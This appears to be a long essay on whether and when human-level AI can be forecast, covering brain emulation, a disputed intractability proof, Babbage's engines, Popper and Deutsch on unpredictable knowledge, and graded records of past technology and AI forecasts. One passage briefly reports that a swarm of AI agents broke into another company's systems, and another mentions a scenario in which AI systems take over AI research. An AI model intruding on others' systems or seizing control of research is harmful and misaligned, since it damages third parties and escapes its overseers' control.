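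More data might not be enough either. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, and they already knew how it worked. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processed information.

Work on the fly is more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a simulation with very simple model neurons. Activating the simulated neurons that sense sugar also activated the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and experiments on live flies confirmed many of the model's other predictions. Crude equations may therefore be good enough for some circuits. But the simulated fly can't learn, and reproducing one reflex is far from reproducing everything a fly does in a day.

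In late 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They built it from databases of cell types and typical connections, so it doesn't copy any particular mouse's cortex or contain what a mouse has learned. Money might pay for the vast amount of scanning needed to emulate a human brain, but emulation would also require an understanding of neurons that nobody has.

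### A proof that training cannot work

Developers have mostly trained their systems instead. They start with a program full of adjustable numbers, show it many examples, and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers until the program's answers improve. As Carlsmith puts it, training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make. Training also takes far more computation than running the finished program. One image-recognition network he cites needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Hardware that could run a human-level system might therefore be nowhere near enough to train one.

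*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that finding a human-like program by learning from data is intractable, so no amount of hardware that people could realistically build would be enough. The paper accepts that thinking may be a form of computation and that such a program is possible in principle.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. If a method needs n^2 steps, a problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps. If it needs 2^n steps, the same problem takes about 10^30 steps, which would take the cluster of 100,000 B200s two centuries. At size 200, the cluster would need far longer than the age of the universe.

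Van Rooij and her co-authors imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like program and has every advantage. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what humans do in them, without errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. A suitable program definitely exists, and it fits in her computer's memory. She even has a very low bar to clear. If A(s) is what her program does in situation s, B_s is the set of things a human might do there and B is the set of all possible behaviours, she needs

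Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. If two of ten possible behaviours are human-like, the fraction is 20%. The extra amount, ε(n), can be tiny and can shrink as situations get more complex, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. She also doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies pairs made up of a string of n binary digits and a single further digit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts the last digit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given an assumption about hard problems that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. The argument then runs:

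1. Suppose that a fast learning method M could always do Dr Ingenia's job.
2. Give M the pairs from the puzzle, as if each string were a situation and each final digit were what a human did.
3. Test the program that M produces on new pairs, and repeat the process several times to guard against bad luck.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, none does.
5. M would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so there is no such M.

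"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any system built in the next few decades is "so astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind" that claims of inevitable AGI are false. It describes existing systems as decoys that look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

### The gap in the proof

The proof goes wrong in moving from humans to the puzzle. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that Dr Ingenia needs a method that can learn human behaviour, whereas the proof gives M pairs that could follow almost any pattern. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle. The theorem rules out only a method that quickly learns every learnable pattern, which computer scientists already knew to be out of reach.

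Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to human behaviour, so the same argument would "prove" that no computer can feasibly learn to label the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The argument would also "prove" that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

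Real learning methods succeed because they are better at finding some patterns than others, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias. The networks that learned ImageNet had a structure that suited natural images. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules, and writers mostly produce grammatical sentences. Children learn to behave like people from a modest number of examples, presumably because evolution has given them suitable biases.

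One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that scramble their input beyond recovery, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that a learner who could see the intermediate steps would find the task easier. If someone encrypts messages with a secret key that the learner never sees, the learner will certainly fail, but that failure has little to do with intelligence. A successful repair would also need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

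Language models also seem to pose a difficulty for van Rooij and her co-authors. These models predict the next word of human writing far better than a random choice from the dictionary would, which is roughly the bar set for Dr Ingenia. The researchers could answer that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow more complex, so success in simple cases proves nothing about hard ones. That is true of the mathematics, but evidence of failure in the hard cases would then have to come from testing actual systems.

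Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and perhaps nobody will ever find the biases that human-level AI needs. If his reply is right, the question is still which methods people will discover, as it was before the theorem.

### Babbage's engines

A good method isn't always enough, as the history of the computer shows. In 1834 the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer made of brass and steel. It had a "store" for numbers and a "mill" that did arithmetic on them, like a modern computer's memory and processor. Punched cards would give it instructions, and it would be able to repeat steps or vary the next step according to an earlier result. With unlimited memory it would have been universal in Turing's sense. But when Babbage died in 1871 he had built only a small part of the mill, and working general-purpose computers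 did not appear until the 1940s.

A common explanation is that Victorian workshops couldn't make parts accurately enough. The Science Museum in London tested this on another of Babbage's machines, Difference Engine No. 2, which he designed in the late 1840s and never built. It produces mathematical tables by repeated addition. The museum's team worked from his drawings, correcting a few errors. They used modern machine tools for many of the parts, but kept to a precision that Victorian engineers could have achieved. They completed the calculating section in 1991, and it worked, giving results to 31 digits. They completed the printer in 2002.

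So inaccurate parts would not have prevented that machine from working. There was evidence of this at the time, because Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, had completed a smaller difference engine by 1853. The Analytical Engine is less certain, because it needed similar parts in much greater numbers, Babbage never stopped revising the plans, and the museum's machine can do only one kind of calculation. That machine's success makes it likely that a working Analytical Engine was physically possible with Victorian materials, but it doesn't show that anybody could have organised and paid for one.

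Babbage's project most clearly lacked sustained effort. The British government had already spent about £17,000 on his first Difference Engine, a very large sum at the time. Work on it stopped in 1833 after he quarrelled with his engineer, Joseph Clement, and ministers were unwilling to pay for a more ambitious machine. His hardware, even if it would have worked, was also poorly suited to the task. The builders of the 1940s had electrical relays and valves, which the telephone and radio industries had already made in large numbers, and wartime governments as customers. A forecaster who had studied Babbage's plans in 1840 might sensibly have said that a general-purpose computer was ten years away, which would have been about ninety years too early.

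### Effort and method in 2026

Human-level AI is now in roughly the opposite position, with abundant money and no agreed design. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Over the same period, the computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result each year to about a third of what it was the year before.

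Investment can't keep growing at that rate for long. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and another ten years of such growth would multiply that by about 9,500, to many times the output of the world economy. The other two trends don't depend on ever-larger budgets in the same way. Genewein and colleagues calculate that together they would still cut the cost of a fixed task at least fourfold each year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. Babbage could not expect the price of gears to fall like that, but if these trends continued, a human-level system that was extremely expensive to run at first would not stay so for long.

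The systems of 2026 settle some questions of feasibility, because anything a machine has done is feasible. Genewein and colleagues list examples besides the Riemann proof: AI systems have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and have found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Training can therefore produce these abilities on existing hardware, without a scan of anyone's brain. Van Rooij and her co-authors could still call such systems decoys, since a program may do a person's work without resembling a person, but most definitions of human-level AI are based on the work a system can do.

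These successes don't show whether training can produce the remaining abilities, such as learning an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience or doing manual work in a stranger's house. More computing power and examples might be enough, or the method might lack something nobody has identified. Genewein and colleagues, who work for a company that is trying to build AGI, think progress might continue without a major obstacle until at least 2030, but that the current approach might equally reach its limits by then. One possible obstacle is a shortage of good training data, which developers may be able to overcome by having systems learn from their own attempts at tasks.

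If the current approach stalls, that won't show that human-level AI is infeasible. By 1871 Babbage had spent much of the previous four decades on the Analytical Engine without finishing it, and an observer might reasonably have taken this as evidence that nobody could build a general-purpose computer.

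## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

If human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, its date depends on when somebody has the idea. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no scientific method can predict such things. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he attacked what he called historicism, the belief, which he found in Marxism above all, that history follows laws from which one can tell how it will turn out. He had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935, but he thought they showed only that historicism was a fruitless method. In the 1957 preface, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he added what he considered a refutation:

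1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it collapses.

The argument depends on its second step. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* gives the example of someone in 1901 who predicts the general theory of relativity. To say exactly what physicists would formulate, she would already have to know Einstein's equations, and then nobody would need to discover them.

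Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. He offered one in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he argued that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a computer could not state today the exact result it will reach next week without first doing the work that produces it.

He also applied the conclusion to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them, so an economist can still predict how a sugar tax will affect sales.

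### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch, who takes much of his philosophy from Popper, calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can know yet. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, he imagined someone in 1900 trying to forecast how the world would produce its energy. Physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew it could be a source of power. Even if the forecaster had somehow known that nuclear power was coming, he might have concluded that the world would need much less coal and oil, so carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. He would have been wrong, partly because he couldn't have foreseen an environmental movement that turned people against nuclear energy.

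Deutsch told Walker that saying people will solve some problem "within X years" is prophecy, and that if he had ever written that way about ageing, he shouldn't have. By contrast, an astronomer who says where Mars will be in 2100 is making a prediction, because a well-tested theory explains the orbit and human life would have to change enormously before anyone could move the planet.

Deutsch thinks AGI requires a theory nobody has yet, so he regards any date for it as prophecy. But if existing training methods would produce a human-level system with a hundred times as much computing power, the date would depend mainly on how fast companies could pay for and build chip factories and power stations, which a forecaster can estimate from experience.

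Nobody knows which of these situations we are in. Deutsch himself says we also cannot know which parts of the future new knowledge will affect. A forecaster can still say "by 2032, if present methods are enough" and explain why. To give a date without that condition, she would have to assign a probability to present methods being enough.

In a passage that noah quotes in *The Unknowable Future*, Deutsch writes that if new knowledge will significantly affect an outcome, no good explanation can predict even its probability. He does accept probabilities that come from an explanation. For instance, he thinks astronomers can calculate how likely the Earth is to collide with something from the asteroid belt over the coming millennium, but not how likely it is to collide with an object from farther away.

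This is a much stronger claim than Popper's second step. Even if nobody can know a discovery before it is made, people might still be reasonably confident that someone will make it.

### Knowing that without knowing what

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now. The article compares this to a professor who tells his students that they won't know some of the exam answers because they can't know answers they don't know. This doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is sound, but it makes little practical difference, since even the article accepts that unknown discoveries will probably shape history.

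*Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*, a post on a University of Turku blog, offers a more useful reply, which is that the argument applies only to the content of discoveries, and that isn't all one might want to know. Nobody can say whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but the people who fund the big fusion experiments can reasonably expect those experiments to settle the question. Similarly, a programmer can often estimate when a long computation will finish without knowing the result.

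The post also quotes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because stating the prediction already requires the concept. Since Turing's day, however, people have described what a human-level AI would do, so the concept already exists and only the method is missing. Mises Wire mentions that some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. The forecasters who gave dates for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis also knew exactly what had to be proved, although none could have written the proof.

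So there is no contradiction in giving a date for human-level AI. The forecaster still needs a reason to prefer one date to another, and the rate at which discoveries happen might be one. Nobody can say which atom in a lump of radium will decay next, yet about half of the atoms will decay within 1,600 years. Deutsch could reply that quantum theory explains the steady rate of decay, whereas no theory explains the rate at which people have ideas. That reply seems right for a single missing idea, which has no track record, but it is less convincing for large numbers of small inventions. Some measures of technology have improved quite steadily for decades, even though nobody could have described the later inventions in advance. Deutsch follows Popper in denying that a past regularity is ever in itself a reason to expect more of the same, though most forecasters think it is, at least for a while.

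Another reason might be that there are many ways to succeed. In *The Principle of Optimism*, Deutsch tells of a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. The prisoner explains that within a year the king might die, the horse might die, or the horse might talk. He might also escape, or learn a trick that makes the horse seem to talk. He needs only one of these to happen, even if each is unlikely.

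The arithmetic can be striking. Suppose that ten lines of research each have a 10% chance of producing human-level AI by 2050, and that they succeed or fail independently. Then

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The forecaster doesn't have to know which of the ten approaches will work. But if all ten need the same missing idea, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one works could be as low as 10%. Brain emulation and training are fairly separate routes, but ten companies training similar networks are not. The forecaster also needs a basis for giving each approach a 10% chance. Deutsch draws no probability from the story. He concludes that the prisoner shouldn't plan as if the idea that could save him will never exist.

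Deutsch treats the Moon landing in the same way. In 1962 President Kennedy said that the spacecraft would need metal alloys that nobody had invented yet. Deutsch argues that people could rationally expect the mission to succeed without judging its probability, which nobody could know until far into the project. But Kennedy also set a deadline, the end of the decade, and the astronauts landed in July 1969. Evidently people can sometimes meet a deadline even when the work depends on new inventions. In 1970 the US Congress called for the conquest of cancer by 1976, and that deadline was missed. Cancer researchers in 1970 lacked the fairly good list of problems that rocket engineers had in 1962.

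### From moonshine to a delivery date

The history of nuclear energy shows how much easier it is to predict when a technology will arrive once the main discoveries have been made. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He had some grounds, because the methods then available used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he saw a way round the energy problem. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could spread by itself.

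Szilard was the first to see that a chain reaction was possible, and he patented the idea in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work, and years of searching failed to find it. He was giving up on the idea when he wrote to the Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, on 21 December 1938 to suggest withdrawing it. That same week, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, were writing up the first evidence that neutrons split uranium, which was the fact Szilard had been missing.

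By the following summer, Szilard had confirmed that uranium gives off more neutrons when it splits. He and Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a chain reaction was almost certain in the immediate future, and that bombs were conceivable but much less certain. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that Szilard could not have told Roosevelt that the first weapon would be ready to test in six years, though that information would have been valuable.

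By the end of 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, could predict when one type of bomb would be ready. He wrote on 30 December that the simpler design, which fired one piece of uranium into another, should be ready about 1 August 1945, and he was right almost to the day. He no longer hoped to have the other design, which squeezed a ball of plutonium, by late spring, because his scientists had run into problems they couldn't yet solve. They tested a bomb of that design on 16 July 1945.

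This fits Deutsch's distinction well. Groves could date the bomb whose physics his staff understood, and his earlier hopes for the other bomb had failed because that bomb depended on unsolved problems. But those hopes were wrong by only a month or two, so an unsolved problem doesn't always make a date worthless. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether the field is now more like nuclear physics in 1933, with a central discovery still to come, or in 1944, with mostly engineering left.

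### Fifty years, or a thousand

Even an inventor who is close to success may not know it. In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider that produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. In a 1908 speech Wilbur recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the figure as a thousand years. Both versions rest on memories from years later.

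That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of many wing shapes for themselves. They flew on 17 December 1903, about ten weeks after *The New York Times* had suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

Wilbur's remark is almost a textbook case of a predictor who can't predict his own results, since he would measure most of what he lacked in August by Christmas. But Popper's argument would have justified him only in saying that he didn't know. He was discouraged, and he concluded that flight was a long way off because he couldn't see how to achieve it.

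Deutsch argues that such mistakes tend towards pessimism, because people who try to know the unknowable imagine the future's problems without its solutions. noah repeats Deutsch's example of the physicist Albert Michelson, who said in 1894 that the chance of new discoveries ever supplanting the fundamental laws of physics was exceedingly remote. Relativity and quantum mechanics supplanted them within a few decades. If Deutsch is right, forecasts of human-level AI should also tend to be too late, though he doesn't draw that conclusion.

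A few famous stories can't establish a general bias. People repeat what Rutherford and Wright said because the inventions they had doubted arrived soon afterwards, but they rarely repeat the predictions of sceptics who were right. Turing and Clarke were too optimistic, expecting thinking machines by about 2000.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Popper noticed another difficulty, which is that a forecast can help to cause the event it predicts. He called this the Oedipus effect. In the Greek legend, a prophecy that Oedipus will kill his father leads his parents to abandon him as a baby, and he later kills his father because he doesn't recognise him.

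In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require and when, so that the makers of lenses, chemicals and machine tools could have their products ready at the same time. Moore's law held partly because companies were working to it. Physics also had to allow smaller components, and customers had to want them.

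Forecasts of human-level AI could hasten its arrival in much the same way, by attracting money and talented people. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching capital investment, among other signs, as evidence of what is coming, because investors have their own money at stake. But investors also read forecasts, so a surge of investment may partly result from the predictions it appears to confirm.

Forecasts can also cause delay. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out its unreleased model Astra reaching the "critical" level of hacking ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Later that month the company announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking AI companies to coordinate on the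 speed of progress, and Altman said he agreed.

OpenAI restricted work on Astra partly because of the progress it expected and partly because a swarm of its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. Still, it acted before it had established how capable the model was, and Amodei was worried about AI systems speeding up the development of their successors, which he thought was only starting to happen. A two-week pause hardly matters to a forecast for 2050, but a long slowdown across the industry could make a forecast for 2028 wrong, even if the forecaster had understood the technology perfectly.

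A public forecast can in principle be accurate even when people's reactions to it change the outcome. Suppose that human-level AI would arrive in 2034 if everyone expected it in 2046 or later, and that governments delay it by six months for every year that a trusted forecast falls before 2046. If the forecaster announces 2034, the delay is six years and the AI arrives in 2040. If she announces 2038, the delay is four years and she is right. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly mild conditions, chiefly that a small change in the forecast doesn't produce a sudden jump in the response. But to find it, she would have to know how governments will react, which may be harder to predict than the technology.

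She could instead publish several dates, each assuming a different response. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of conditional forecast, which would show how the expected date changes with investment, strategy or diplomacy. They also think officials would find it more useful, since knowing only that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives them little idea whether they could change that chance.

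## How well long-range forecasts have done

Popper's and Deutsch's arguments concern what anyone could know in advance. Another way to judge forecasters is to collect forecasts whose dates have passed and count how many came true. The result depends a good deal on who counts and how.

### Weapons of the year 2020

The most encouraging count comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They gathered predictions, published between 1991 and 2000, about the equipment armies would have by 2020. Their five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. They reduced the predictions to 81 short statements, for example that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1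 (entirely true). A technology counted if a finished system had passed its tests, if someone was selling it, or if any country was using it, even experimentally.

The average score was 0.76. Statements about gathering and using information averaged 0.87, while those about physical things such as guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti mention a similar pattern in Richard Albright's 2002 review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright suggested this was because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

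It is hard to tell how impressive a score of 0.76 is, because nobody measured how difficult the predictions were to get right. One, from a book published in 2000, was that a mortar round would be precision-guided, but the Swedish army had had such a round, Strix, since the mid-1990s. Kott and Perconti also left out predictions too vague to grade, and they deleted caveats, so a technology that a writer had called possible if research went well became one that would be available. They didn't count technologies that arrived but that none of their sources had predicted, though they say such a miss is as serious as a false alarm.

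Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Shannon Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14% of technology forecasts made eleven or more years ahead succeeded. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies defined success. Fye's study counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted year, with a margin of 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 therefore succeeded only if the event came between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as fully correct if what it predicted existed by 2020, even if it had appeared in 1998. Fye's low success rate is more relevant to dating the arrival of human-level AI, because the study tested whether forecasts got the timing right.

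### Forecasts that nobody can grade

Three years after his review of AI forecasts, Muehlhauser looked for better evidence on forecasts of every kind that looked ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that he couldn't learn much from the studies he found, including Kott and Perconti's. He also commissioned a new study from researchers who had worked with Fye, but had trouble learning from that too.

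Vague wording was one obstacle to judging the forecasts. In 1964 forecasters predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that only did well on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. If chess was enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Otherwise it failed.

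Exact forecasts can also be hard to grade. Muehlhauser lists a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was wrong, but it was much more useful than many correct forecasts.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Without stated probabilities, nobody can check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but far too confident if they gave each one 90%. Muehlhauser adds that most of these forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody seems to have planned to check their answers.

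The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems. He asked experts for probabilities on precisely worded questions about world politics, then waited to see what happened. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators on the study, the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons persisted even in forecasts 25 years ahead.

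So long-range forecasting is not always hopeless. But Tetlock and his colleagues chose things that seldom change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Only a few countries were plausible candidates for a nuclear bomb, and other countries had already shown how to build one. AI, by contrast, has changed quickly, and there is no agreed example of human-level AI.

### Ninety-five predictions about AI

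The best-known study of AI forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a database of 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor had given a range.

Armstrong and Sotala found that the predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert, 21 out of 62, placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The non-experts' predictions had almost the same pattern, and so did 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were no better than the non-experts'.

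That conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet, though people still repeat it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the database had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil and Moravec were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

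Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Of the people working specifically on AGI, 54% expected it in 10 to 25 years and 8% in more than 75. The figures were 27% and 23% for other AI researchers, and 13% and 50% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The difference between the groups doesn't show that the experts knew more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

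The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it appears. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if it named an earlier date, so the failures were bound to be mostly short-range. Forecasters who always say "twenty years" are also not necessarily ignoring the evidence. A radium atom that has lasted a thousand years is as likely to last another thousand as it was to last the first thousand, so the correct forecast of its remaining life never changes. If human-level AI depended on a single insight that could come at any time, a sensible forecast might also stay at twenty years for a long time.

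The database is also a poor sample of what people believed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped assemble it, noted in 2013 that people who thought AI was close were more likely to publish a prediction. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is less open to that objection. Muehlhauser (2016) reports that 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first group was wrong, and the second was right only if one agrees with Agüera y Arcas that the first large language models were already AGI. The largest group was right on most other definitions, but its answer covered any date from 2023 on.

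Muehlhauser also found that some notorious failed forecasts were less foolish than they sound. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and others who dealt with the reporter said he had made up quotations. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", a range too wide to plan around but not yet proven wrong.

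Experts have also been too pessimistic. In a 1989 survey, 43 participants in the World Computer Chess Championship predicted when a program would beat the human world champion, which happened in 1997. MIRI reports that one person named the right year, 13 named years from 1992 to 1995, 28 named later years, including 11 who chose 2010 or beyond, and one said never. Kurzweil came very close by extending the trend in the strength of chess programs.

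### Forecasts since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has collected more careful forecasts about AI. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, mostly on politics and economics) spent four months on questions about threats to humanity. They gave probabilities, argued in teams and could revise their answers, and the Institute paid for accuracy and good explanations.

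By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three concerned scores on the tests MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI did so in July 2025.

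| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were closely related, because the same general progress in language models lay behind them. Someone who was wrong about that progress would have been wrong about all four, so it is fairer to count the results as one large surprise than as four. Multiplying the superforecasters' figures gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation treats the outcomes as unrelated.

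The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among the superforecasters and $3.50 among the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Errors like these can't be corrected by assuming that technology will always arrive sooner than forecast, or that it will always arrive later.

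Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

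The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of more than 330 computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the programming problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent results suggest that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

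Forecasters did better on 2025 as a whole. According to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from the research group Epoch AI, the median forecast in one survey was about right on two tests (AI research engineering and advanced mathematics) and fairly close on two more (computer use and software repair). It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Epoch AI thinks one reason was that people talked about how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend.

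Some forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. When the group later graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the things it could measure had gone at roughly two-thirds of the predicted speed. At that rate, three years of predicted progress take four and a half. The scenario was still closer to what happened than a forecast of no progress would have been, and the group deserves credit for making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong and for publishing the result.

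### Sixty-nine years between two questions

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project that Grace helped to found. For the 2023 survey, she and her colleagues wrote to people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some gave the years by which they thought the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years.

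These are two ways of asking for the same probability distribution, so they should produce the same dates. Sarma and colleagues note that such changes in framing can shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years.

The wording of the target made a much bigger difference. The same survey put HLMI at 2047 and full automation of labour 69 years later, at 2116, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

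The survey instructed respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, but Sarma and colleagues explain full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as ability. Machines may be able to do a job long before employers use them for it, and some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, as the RAND report does. The questions also led up to the target differently. People who had to date full automation first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then had to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about judges or priests may well give a later date than someone who has thought about "tasks".

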